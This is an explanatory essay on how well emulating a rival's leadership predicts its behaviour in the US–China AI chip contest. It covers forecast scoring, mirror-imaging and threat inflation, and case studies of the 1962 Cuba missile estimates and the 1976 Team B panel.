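# How reliably emulating a rival's leadership predicts its behaviour in an AI race

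## What emulating a rival's leadership means and how its forecasts are scored

Leadership emulation means predicting a rival government's decisions by reasoning or role-playing as its leaders, or by simulating them on a computer. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and research institutes used it on the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Some now use it on China, whose contest with the United States over artificial intelligence depends heavily on access to advanced computer chips. A typical question is what Beijing will do if Washington tightens its chip export rules.

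American officials had reason to ask this in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China had suspended until 27 November a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. It could respond to the rule simply by letting the suspension expire, which would restore the ban, as Stan (2026) noted in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*.

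Someone emulating the Chinese leadership would take President Xi Jinping's position and work out what to do from there. Xi was about to meet President Trump in Shenzhen, a Communist Party congress was due in 2027, and the minerals gave Xi leverage. These facts support two answers. A player who thinks that Xi cannot look weak before a congress would let the ban return, while one who thinks that he wants a quiet year before it would extend the pause. China's Commerce Ministry extended the pause on 24 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Besides taking Xi's position, the emulator needs a reason to prefer one plausible account of his motives to another.

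### The forms it takes

The simplest form of emulation is a written profile of the leader. CIA analysts prepare "visit pieces" for presidents who are about to meet a foreign counterpart. CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage* checked 34 intelligence reports on African leaders from 1961 to 1987 against memos, public statements and press accounts of the meetings. In the best pieces, analysts described the visitor's personality, goals and domestic situation, warned of likely quarrels, and gave an outlook for the leader or the country. The results were mixed. Analysts correctly told the Nixon White House that Mobutu of Zaire wanted to look independent while staying on good terms with Washington, but they repeatedly failed to foresee that African visitors would bring up world issues such as Berlin or Lebanon.

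One analyst can do role thinking alone, by imagining how each party to a conflict sees the situation and predicting its decision from that. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, gave this name to the familiar advice to stand in the other person's shoes. It takes little effort, and analysts do it all the time. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA's textbook on analytical error, Heuer does not count it as role-playing. He argues that analysts break their habits of mind only by acting out a part with people who are acting other parts.

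In a live red team or wargame, people act out the parts. A red team is a group assigned to think and act as the adversary. A wargame has players on opposing sides and an umpire or model that works out the results. When several people each play one party and deal with one another, and the organiser takes the outcome as the forecast, the exercise is called a simulated interaction. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends it for questions such as how competitors will respond to a price cut, and advises choosing players who somewhat resemble the people they represent. Working as a group gives players an opponent who responds to their moves. Heuer thought a useful political game could be run in a day, starting from the current situation and one made-up intelligence report.

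A rule-based computer model replaces the players with written instructions, such as "if the enemy mobilises and the army is losing, consider escalation". *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary* (Davis, 2016) describes three decades of such models at RAND, an American research institute. They represented Soviet leaders, Saddam Hussein, Kim Jong Il and the heads of al Qaeda, and ranged from complex programs to very simple schemes. Because the rules are written down, other people can criticise the assumptions. The modeller can also build a second model of Saddam that reasons differently, which Davis values because best estimates of adversaries' thinking have often been wrong. The models still leave out any factor their builders did not think to include.

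The newest form of emulation gives a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) a persona prompt, which tells it to answer as a particular person or office-holder. In practice, prompts can be looser. The one printed in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) tells the model to act as an experienced intelligence analyst at a think tank, supplies country profiles and past incidents, and asks for the decisions of five governments. The model is therefore doing role thinking for all five. In each round, it chooses one economic, one security and one diplomatic action for each government from a fixed list, so it cannot propose a move that the list omits.

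Prompts that describe an individual also have problems. *Decoding the Human Factor* (2026) reports that only a fraction of a long persona description meaningfully affects a model's predictions. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports a centre-left lean in the votes models predicted when emulating members of that parliament. If this lean comes from a model's default politics, those politics may well also bias its predictions of how a Politburo member would act.

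### Four different products

People who commission these exercises often do not say which of at least four outputs they want. One is a list of moves Beijing might make, such as restoring the minerals ban, investigating an American company, speeding up its own chip programme, or waiting. Another is an explanation of motives, for example that Xi values the trade truce more than the computing power. A third is a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance that the ban returns within a month. A fourth is a single prediction, such as that the ban will not return.

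An exercise can produce a useful list of a rival's possible responses and still predict the wrong one. Suppose a red team names four Chinese responses, including one that nobody in Washington had considered, but picks the wrong one as most likely. The list would still help officials prepare for surprises, but the prediction would not help those who planned around it. This distinction partly explains why respected writers seem to disagree about gaming. Heuer says that gaming gives no "right" answer but makes players see a problem afresh, which is a claim about identifying possible responses and motives. Armstrong treats the players' decisions as the forecast, a much stronger claim that needs testing against real outcomes.

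Motives are the hardest of the four to check. Beijing's extension of its minerals pause was public, but The Straits Times collected different explanations for it. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that the early announcement could have been a message to Trump. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University saw an effort to preserve the truce and stop the AI dispute from spilling over. Both explanations fit the extension, so we can't tell from it which emulator understood Xi better. The difference matters for the next forecast because the two explanations could lead to different predictions if Trump's attitude changed.

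### Mirror-imaging and threat inflation

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival sees the world and weighs choices as one does oneself. Heuer treats any sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government" as a sign of it. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site, but many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed it because they thought Pretoria had no enemy against which a nuclear bomb would be useful. In 1998 experts assumed that fear of American sanctions would dissuade India's new government from testing nuclear weapons, but it tested them anyway. The error persists despite textbook warnings, and *Blinded By Bias* (2025), published by the Dutch research institute HCSS, lists it among the reasons policymakers misjudged Russia before the invasion of Ukraine.

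"Mirror image" can also mean that two rivals share the same hostile view of each other, which is different from projecting one's own reasoning onto the other side. In 1961 the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used the phrase this way when he reported that Soviet citizens' distorted picture of America matched the American picture of them, with each side seeing the other as the aggressor. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, finds the same pattern between Washington and Beijing today.

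Threat inflation means overstating a rival's capabilities or hostile aims relative to what later evidence shows. The standard example is the "missile gap". In December 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies' joint written judgement, forecast up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. The actual number in 1961 was four, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Lacking information, the agencies assumed something near the worst case because they believed that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more defence than necessary. But in the early 1950s they substantially underestimated Soviet military manpower.

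Correcting for one of these errors can produce the other. An analyst who projects American reasoning onto Moscow is usually filling a gap in knowledge. Once the analyst stops, something else has to fill that gap, and for an adversary the most readily available material is hostile doctrine. The analyst may also discard real restraints, such as a missile that does not work yet, along with the false ones ("they would never risk it, because we would not"). The case to examine for this is Team B, the outside panel of 1976 that the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits with exposing mirror-imaging at the CIA. Conversely, someone determined not to inflate the threat may say that the rival is merely as frightened as we are, which is mirror-imaging again unless there is evidence for it.

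More empathy does not reliably fix this. Abbe concludes that taking the adversary's perspective can make matters worse when fear is already high. One plausible reason is that an American who vividly imagines feeling encircled, as a Chinese general might, may then expect the general to strike. Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", which means looking for information that would test one's assumptions.

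### Scoring a forecast

The obvious measure is the hit rate, the share of predictions that came true, but it means little unless it is compared with the rate from guessing. With four equally likely options, a guesser is right 25 per cent of the time. Knowledge at Wharton reports that unaided forecasters of real conflicts were right 27 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve, while role-players were right 61 per cent of the time.

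Real options are seldom equally likely, so forecasts should be compared with the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases. If Washington had issued 20 chip rules and Beijing had retaliated within a month after 8 of them, the base rate of retaliation would be 40 per cent. A forecaster who knew nothing about China and always predicted "no retaliation" would be right 12 times out of 20, a hit rate of 60 per cent. An emulation with a hit rate of 55 per cent on the same cases would be less accurate than that forecaster, even if its players knew Xi's speeches well.

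The hit rate also hides which mistakes a forecaster made. Suppose a second forecaster predicts retaliation in 16 of the 20 cases, catching all 8 real ones and raising 8 false alarms. It scores 12 out of 20, the same as the first forecaster, which missed all 8. Which forecaster is worse depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Subtract one from the other, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Here are three invented forecasts of Chinese retaliation:

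| Chip rule | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Retaliation (1) | 0.04 |
| B | 0.6 | None (0) | 0.36 |
| C | 0.3 | None (0) | 0.09 |

The errors add up to 0.49, and dividing by the three cases gives a Brier score of about 0.16. A forecaster who gave the base rate of 0.4 each time would have errors of 0.36, 0.16 and 0.16, for a score of about 0.23. If we count any forecast above one half as a "yes", both forecasters got two cases out of three right, so their hit rates are the same, but the emulator has the better, lower Brier score.

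Misplaced confidence also worsens the score. If the emulator had put the probability of retaliation after rule B at 0.95, the score would have risen to 0.34, worse than forecasting 50 per cent every time. Three cases prove very little, because a single decision can change the result. If Beijing had retaliated after rule B, the original forecasts would have scored about 0.10, and the emulator would have looked far more skilful.

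The Brier score penalises a miss and a false alarm of equal size equally, although governments don't consider them equally bad. Governments should allow for that difference when they decide how to act, so that the forecast can remain honest. If failing to prepare for retaliation is nine times as bad as preparing needlessly, a government should prepare whenever the probability exceeds 10 per cent. A forecaster who believes the probability is 15 per cent can therefore report 15 without exaggerating to prompt action. The Cold War estimators whom Garthoff describes put the caution into their estimates, so readers could no longer see what the analysts thought most likely.

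### Why the scores are hard to get

Computing a hit rate requires the full set of forecasts, including the misses, but governments release only some of them. CSIS describes the declassified record it used as "incomplete and riddled with redactions". The outcome may be secret too. A state that steals an AI model or sabotages a data centre will try to hide it, so a correct forecast may be recorded for decades as a false alarm.

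Vague forecasts are easy to reinterpret in hindsight. A National Intelligence Estimate of December 1950, quoted by Garthoff, said the possibility that Moscow had already decided on general war "cannot be disregarded", a claim no later event could have disproved. An estimate of January 1952 judged it unlikely that the Kremlin would deliberately start a global war during 1952. That forecast named an event and a deadline, and lacked only a numerical probability. Forecasts of "retaliation" need to be just as specific. On 17 November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later, it extended the minerals pause. Someone who had predicted that "Beijing will respond firmly" could claim to be right because of the threat, and someone who had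 predicted restraint could claim the same because of the extension. Testing language models on past events adds another problem, because their training data may include the outcomes.

Graders can also confuse a wrong forecast with one that nobody listened to. Before President Nimeiri of Sudan met Ronald Reagan in 1983, CIA analysts warned of Nimeiri's erratic behaviour and worried about a coup. Reagan seemed unconvinced, and a popular uprising removed Nimeiri some 16 months later. CSIS lists this among the "big misses". The analysts had the wrong kind of overthrow in mind, but they saw that Nimeiri's hold on power was weak, and their main failure was not persuading Reagan.

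Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If a red team warns that a chip rule will bring back the minerals ban, and officials soften the rule, the ban stays suspended and the warning looks mistaken, though nobody can observe what the harsher rule would have done. A forecast can also help cause the danger it warns of. Garthoff faults the Cold War estimators for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when American assessments, and the weapons built because of them, helped to shape those plans. An inflated forecast of a rival's AI programme could likewise come true by provoking the rival to build it.

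### What has to be forecast in an AI race, and who decides it

AI race behaviour is whatever a state does because it believes it is competing over AI: speeding up, retaliating, sabotaging, stealing, negotiating or holding back. Retaliation can come within days, usually with an announcement, whereas a decision to speed up may show only years later, in budgets and power stations. A good record of forecasting retaliation is therefore not evidence that a forecaster can predict decisions to speed up.

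Different people are also behind them. Xi can decide whether the truce with Washington survives, but his attention is limited. On the day of the minerals decision, the authorities also opened an investigation into a Politburo member, the fourth of the current political cycle. Ministries draft the countermeasures and choose their timing. The armed forces and security services would plan and carry out most sabotage, theft of secrets or shows of force. Companies determine how much a foreign rule hurts. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose estimates The Straits Times cites, had expected rented overseas data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. Thousands of managers and middlemen will determine whether firms find a way round the new rule, and emulating Xi can't predict whether they will.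 But the result affects what Xi does. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that China's response would depend on the effect on its interests, especially those of its enterprises.

Beijing faces the same problem when it emulates Washington. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the department's announcement (BIS 2026). A Chinese team that had assigned its best player to the role of Commerce Secretary would have been emulating the wrong office.

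## Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping arms to Cuba on a scale American intelligence had not seen before. American officials wanted to know whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would put nuclear missiles there. Intelligence analysts tried to reason as he would and got the answer wrong. Less than six weeks later, a diplomat who knew Khrushchev personally used the same method and correctly forecast how he would end the resulting crisis.

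### How the September estimate reached its answer

On 19 September, the US intelligence agencies approved their forecast without dissent as SNIE 85-3-62, a Special National Intelligence Estimate, the type they wrote for urgent questions. By then American U-2 spy planes had photographed anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba, but Washington had no evidence of the longer-range missiles that could hit American cities, so the estimators had to work out what Moscow intended.

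CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concluded that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was sending arms to deter the American attack that it and Fidel Castro feared. The estimators also believed Soviet leaders recognised that a base for striking the United States might provoke that attack.

Precedent also suggested that Moscow would not put missiles in Cuba. The estimators noted that it had not installed such missiles even in its satellite states, according to the fuller text quoted in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (1962), a review of the agency's performance by CIA officer Richard Lehman. Finally, they considered what a sensible Soviet leader would want. He might like to add to his small force of intercontinental missiles, and might see considerable value in defying the Americans so openly "if they could get away with it", but he would almost certainly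 conclude that the Soviets could not. The estimators thought even a submarine base was more likely than missiles.

Khrushchev had decided months earlier to send the missiles. Lehman calculated that the first large pieces of missile equipment had probably landed at the port of Mariel on 7 or 8 September, more than a week before the agencies approved the estimate. A U-2 photographed the sites on 14 October.

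The estimators correctly saw that Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba, which was a good part of his motive, but they wrongly assumed that missiles would make an invasion more likely. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) explains that Khrushchev expected working missiles to stop the Americans from acting even after they found them. On that reasoning, he needed secrecy only until the missiles were ready, and the danger that the estimators treated as permanent would last a few weeks. Garthoff blames a lack of "estimative empathy", meaning that American intelligence did not appreciate how strong the defensive and deterrent purposes of the deployment were. The analysts had put Cuba's defence at the top of their conclusions, so his criticism is that they did not think this motive through far enough.

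The precedent was also weaker than it looked. That August, during Indonesia's dispute with the Dutch over West New Guinea, Moscow had sped up arms deliveries and let its own personnel operate some of the weapons. Six submarines with Soviet crews went on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. Lehman conceded that the risk was far smaller than in Cuba, but he faulted the estimators for missing the change. They were still thinking of the slow aid programmes of earlier years, although aid to Cuba was already moving faster.

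### Kent's defence

Sherman Kent, who headed the office that drafted the estimate, defended it in the CIA's own journal in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). His argument about the evidence is persuasive. The agency's inspector general reviewed more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba and found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have raised an alarm, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Analysts also had good reason to distrust such reports. Lehman counted 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, all false or mistaken.

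Kent's larger argument is that the analysts missed Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". They had correctly expected the Americans to react fiercely. When Khrushchev discovered that he had misjudged the Americans, he withdrew the missiles. Kent concluded that the analysts' error had, in a way, received "an ex post facto validation".

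Khrushchev may not have blundered. He took a terrible risk and had to retreat publicly, but he won an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, believes Khrushchev's main aim was to protect Castro. If so, he got a good part of what he wanted. Kent later guessed that Khrushchev had seen American resolve softening after setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos, but Smith reports that Khrushchev thought the United States was aggressive. Kent's second attempt to think like Khrushchev may therefore have gone wrong too, even though he knew the outcome by then.

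Even if Khrushchev did make a mistake, the defence does not show that the method is reliable. Suppose an estimator forecasts 100 decisions, gets 90 right, and blames the other ten on foreign leaders' blunders. The hit rate is still 90 per cent, and a government that relied on the ten wrong forecasts was just as unprepared. If every miss can be blamed on the rival, no outcome can count against the estimator. The excuse also applies when warnings matter most, because a leader who misreads his opponent is more likely to start a crisis that neither side wants.

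Kent expected the method to work when the foreign leader was sane, had to discuss the decision with advisers, knew his country's traditional interests, and was well informed. He said that estimators had correctly called "hundreds of cases" of this kind. He gave no count of misses, but the claim is plausible because most governments usually act much as they have before.

It is hard to know in advance whether the conditions hold. In September 1962 the last one was doubtful, because the estimate depended on Khrushchev knowing how angry Americans were about Castro. Smith finds no sign in Kent's article that anyone tested this. Smith calls the imagined Soviet leader "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor", a case of mirror-imaging by people who knew the danger. Kent wondered only afterwards whether the Soviet ambassador had reported the American mood, and whether the Kremlin trusted anything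 that its spies had not stolen. A method that predicts sensible choices can be reliable for routine decisions by well-informed leaders. In other cases, its users need to say how confident they are that the leader sees the situation as they do.

In defending the estimate, Kent considered two alternatives to a firm judgement and rejected both. He argued that listing everything Moscow might do would be useless to a planner, and that always predicting the worst would either frighten officials into bad decisions or teach them to stop listening. He did not discuss a third option, attaching odds, although elsewhere he proposed matching words such as "probable" to numerical odds. If the estimate had put the chance of missiles at one in five, officials might have thought western Cuba worth another flight, whereas at one in a hundred they might reasonably have waited.

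### McCone's different route

Kent's superior, Director of Central Intelligence John McCone, had suspected missiles since early August. According to his own chronology in the CIA document collection *Prelude to Crisis*, he raised the possibility with senior officials on 10 and 21 August, with President Kennedy on the 22nd, and at a White House meeting on the 23rd. He then left for his honeymoon in France and kept arguing his case by cable.

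McCone started from the anti-aircraft missiles that the Soviets were hurriedly installing around Cuba at great expense, and asked what could be worth that much protection. On 10 September he suggested that they were there to keep American planes from seeing medium-range missiles that would arrive later. The CIA's estimators replied the next day that other explanations were more reasonable, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. After receiving the estimate's conclusions, McCone objected again, cabling on 20 September that a missile base would give Moscow an "important and effective trading position" elsewhere in the world, for which it might take unexpected risks.

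McCone was also reasoning about what Khrushchev wanted, but he let Khrushchev's behaviour in Cuba change his estimate of how much risk the Soviet leader would accept. The estimators had based their view of Khrushchev's risk tolerance on past crises and interpreted the Cuban evidence accordingly. The later record partly supports McCone. Lehman noted that the anti-aircraft sites surrounded the areas planned for the missiles, and Khrushchev eventually tried to trade his missiles in Cuba for the American ones in Turkey.

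McCone's inference was far from conclusive, though. Moscow was also supplying anti-aircraft missiles to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq, where it had no nuclear missiles to hide. McCone replied that Cuba's defences seemed to exceed those of most Soviet satellites. He also wrongly expected the missiles to arrive only once the defences could keep American planes away. The first shipment had probably landed before he sent his cable of 10 September, and the U-2 that found the sites in October met no resistance.

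McCone's success may also reflect temperament rather than judgement. On 21 August he had drafted a plan for Cuba that ended with American forces occupying the island. Someone so alarmed by Castro might have suspected missiles on much thinner evidence, and someone who always expects the worst will sometimes be right. Telling the two explanations apart would require examining McCone's other warnings, including those that came to nothing.

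The agencies had already released the estimate when McCone's last objection reached Washington, and they did not revise it. But Kennedy had ordered studies of what missiles in Cuba would mean after McCone's August warnings. In September officials restricted U-2 flights over Cuba because they worried about losing another plane. Lehman found no evidence that anyone used the estimate to argue against flying, so the wrong forecast probably did not cause the delay. On 4 October McCone complained that no plane had covered western Cuba for more than a month. Five days later a group of senior officials backed the flight that found the missiles.

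### Thompson's advice in October

Some critics told Kent that his analysts should have put themselves in the Soviet leaders' place. He replied heatedly that they always tried to. He also described an intelligence service that had set up a red team as a mock Kremlin staff, including former Communists. The team soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" to Soviet problems, which no actual Soviet leader would have considered for a moment. Kent argued that knowing how Communists think does not tell you how the particular men in charge think.

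Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador in Moscow, knew Khrushchev personally. His daughters' biography, *The Kremlinologist* (Thompson and Thompson, 2018), describes how he advised four presidents and had long conversations with Khrushchev. In October 1962 he sat with the ExComm, the group of officials Kennedy gathered to manage the crisis. Kennedy secretly recorded the meetings, and the Los Angeles Times (1997) quotes the tapes from 18 October, when Thompson told him to "make it as easy as possible for [Khrushchev] to back down".

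The advice was tested on 27 October. The day before, Khrushchev had sent a private letter vaguely offering to withdraw the missiles if the Americans pledged not to invade Cuba, according to the notes to the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*. In a second, public message, he now demanded that the United States also give up its Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Kennedy thought this had become the Soviet position. Thompson disagreed. He said the important thing for Khrushchev was being able to say "I saved Cuba; I stopped an invasion", and that he had added the demand about Turkey only to see if he could get it. The history blog Strange History (2012) prints the line under McCone's name, but its commentary credits Thompson with the intervention.

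Kennedy answered the first letter. Participants and historians have disagreed about whose idea this was, and History News Network lists both Thompson and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, among the claimants. Whoever thought of it, Thompson had predicted that Khrushchev would take a way out that he could present as a success, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

Soviet evidence released later supports the prediction but complicates it. On the evening of the 27th, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, whose report to Moscow is now public as *Dobrynin’s Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*. According to the cable, Kennedy offered an assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba if the Soviets stopped work on the bases and took measures to make the weapons unusable. Dobrynin then asked about Turkey. According to the introduction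 to Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962*, the Kennedy administration secretly agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles there.

Khrushchev therefore received more than Thompson had thought necessary. Nobody can know whether he would have accepted the pledge alone, and Dobrynin's cable records the offer but not why Khrushchev accepted it. But because the Turkish part of the deal was secret, the success he could claim in public was the one Thompson had named.

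### Why October was easier to forecast

Khrushchev was trying to mislead the September estimators, who had to guess at a plan he was hiding. Soviet diplomats hinted that the next confrontation would come over Berlin, after the American elections, and Lehman later judged this a smokescreen for the missile shipments. In October, though, Khrushchev needed the Americans to understand his terms, so he wrote them down. Thompson had to decide which of two messages mattered more to Khrushchev.

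The estimators also had more possibilities to consider than Thompson did. Khrushchev could have stopped at anti-aircraft missiles or added bombers, submarines, short-range missiles or long-range ones, and the estimators thought he might still be deciding. By 27 October he could accept Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba, insist that the US also remove its missiles from Turkey, play for time or risk a war. The estimate set no date by which it could be checked, whereas Thompson learned within a day whether he was right. If Khrushchev had refused, Kennedy could have made another offer, as long as fighting had not started.

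Thompson lacked some important facts. Garthoff points out that American intelligence never identified the large Soviet force in Cuba during the crisis, or its short-range nuclear weapons. An American invasion would have met nuclear-armed troops unexpectedly. Thompson's forecast still held because it concerned what Khrushchev could accept politically, which Thompson could judge without knowing every weapon on the island. A forecast of how Khrushchev would respond to an invasion would have depended heavily on that knowledge.

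One correct forecast is only weak evidence that an adviser is skilled. Suppose a skilled adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and a guesser 50 per cent, and that Kennedy initially thought Thompson equally likely to be either. After one correct forecast, the probability that Thompson was skilled would rise from 50 to about 62 per cent. Thompson's long conversations with Khrushchev are a good reason to start above 50 per cent, but they are separate evidence from the forecast, and Kent's Soviet experts also had impressive qualifications.

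Hindsight makes the case look stronger than it is. If ten advisers guessed independently among four equally likely outcomes, the chance that at least one would be right is 94 per cent, and historians would quote that adviser. Thompson probably did better than guessing, because the reason he gave fitted both Khrushchev's first letter and the eventual settlement. A proper test of his skill would also score the predictions in his cables from Moscow.

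## Team B's reading of Soviet aims, 1976

By the mid-1970s American intelligence had first greatly overestimated, and then greatly underestimated, how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would build. Critics thought the underestimate came from misunderstanding what Soviet leaders wanted. In 1976 a panel of these critics, known as Team B, received the agencies' secret evidence and wrote its own account of Soviet aims. The panel found a real fault in the agencies' reasoning, but most of its forecasts turned out to be wrong.

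### Too many missiles, then too few

The overestimates behind the "missile gap" began in late 1957. Until then the agencies had expected the first operational Soviet missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October, they changed their estimate to 1958 or 1959 and forecast hundreds of missiles soon afterwards. Garthoff describes the estimators' reaction as somewhat panicked.

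The estimators did not know how many missiles Soviet factories could make, so their forecasts depended heavily on a guess that Moscow would build as fast as it could. Air Force intelligence was the most confident in this guess and interpreted the evidence accordingly. When Soviet missile tests paused for a long time in 1958–59, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. CIA, Army and Navy analysts correctly suspected technical trouble. Satellite photographs made clear in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile.

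Within two years the estimators were making the opposite mistake. These are some of their forecasts, with Garthoff's figures for what the Soviets deployed:

| Date of estimate | Intercontinental missiles forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | About 200 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
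| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |

In the later forecasts, the estimators assumed that Moscow wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent", meaning enough missiles to retaliate after an American attack. A few hundred in protected silos would suffice. In 1964 they wrote that they did not believe the Soviets would try to match the American total. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figure, expected only 600 to 900 missiles by 1970.

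Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and was already deploying more than 1,000 missiles. The estimators had assumed that Moscow shared the American theory of deterrence. Their forecasts would have been much closer if they had assumed instead that it would behave as the United States did. Mirror-imaging can therefore give quite different answers depending on whether analysts project their own country's theory or its behaviour onto the rival.

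It also distorted forecasts of Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960, the agencies still expected far too many intercontinental missiles, but they thought Moscow would need only about 250 launchers for shorter-range ones. It built 709. American estimators called these shorter-range forces "peripheral" because they could not reach the United States. Soviet leaders did not see them that way, because NATO's nuclear forces were close by.

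### How the panel was chosen

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, wanted a second opinion. In August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to order a competitive analysis, in which outsiders would study the same evidence as the intelligence agencies and draw their own conclusions. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already in preparation, and the other agency heads unanimously supported him. The board did so, found weaknesses in the estimate, and asked again for a competitive analysis in April 1976.

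George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Anne Cahn's *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* attributes the change to election-year politics, because Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party. Cahn had worked on arms control in the Carter administration and was a severe critic of the exercise.

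One panel studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and a third Soviet objectives. The third became famous, and "Team B" usually means this panel alone. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it, and its members included Paul Nitze, a veteran of several administrations, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a government arms-control official. They had twelve weeks at most. Sherman Kent, whose office had drafted the mistaken Cuba estimate, was among those who briefed them.

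Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges that the organisers deliberately chose members known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The members had to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates indicated. But capable people can make a good case for many false claims, and nobody asked another panel to argue that Soviet aims were more modest.

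Team B practised a form of leadership emulation on paper. It was not a red team in the usual sense, since no one played the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev or made moves for him.

### The argument from doctrine

Team B began with the intelligence agencies' sources. Satellites and listening devices could show what weapons the Soviets had but not what they wanted them for. Analysts who never studied that question still needed an answer to make sense of the data, and the panel thought they had unconsciously supplied an American one. They assumed that Soviet leaders, like Americans, regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and saw armies as a drain on living standards, and so expected those leaders to shift money to consumers once they felt safe.

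Team B based its alternative on Soviet military writings, Russian history and Soviet weapons. It thought Soviet leaders sought worldwide dominance and treated nuclear weapons as one more means of coercion. Under Khrushchev, it believed, they had considered the Western theory of deterrence, but they decided during the 1960s that a nuclear war could be fought and won. Soviet theorists wrote about the "correlation of forces", the overall balance of military, economic and political strength. Their doctrine called for caution when the balance was unfavourable and decisive action when it was favourable, so Team B expected Moscow to grow bolder as it grew stronger. It judged that within ten years the Soviets "may well expect" to have enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests by force, and that a nearer danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

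This forecast depended on Soviet leaders believing their own doctrine. Team B argued that Communist rulers could not tell their officials one thing and mean another without confusing the people who had to carry out their orders. The argument is reasonable, but officials can also repeat a doctrine for years because contradicting it would end their careers. Anyone reading Beijing's published ambitions for AI has to decide how far to accept Team B's argument.

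Team B was less reasonable in how it treated Soviet restraint. It conceded that Moscow had usually backed away from confrontations with the United States, even when doing so was humiliating, but it attributed this to military weakness. Given that explanation, past caution could not count against Team B's theory of Soviet aims. The only way to test the theory was to wait and see what the Soviets did once they were stronger.

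Some of the evidence from Russian culture was also poor. To show that Soviet military thinking was offensive, the panel cited an eighteenth-century treatise by Field Marshal Suvorov, translating its title as the "science of conquest". Cahn points out that the Russian means the science of winning, or of victory, a subject that generals everywhere study.

### Scoring the claims

Team B's clearest numerical forecast concerned the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. The panel expected perhaps 500 by early 1984, but the Soviets had 235 by then. It also thought the plane could threaten the United States, whereas the CIA believed Moscow intended it for Europe and China. Team B listed the evidence for the CIA's view, including the lack of a large tanker fleet, the short training missions and the absence of flights from Arctic bases. It replied that the Soviets were working on a new tanker, and that the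 Americans planned to refuel their own FB-111 bomber on its way to Soviet targets.

This comes close to the mirror-imaging the panel condemned. In 1954 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 850 tankers by 1959, but they acquired about 70. Garthoff blames that error on projecting American priorities onto Soviet planners. The CIA turned out to be right about the Backfire's mission.

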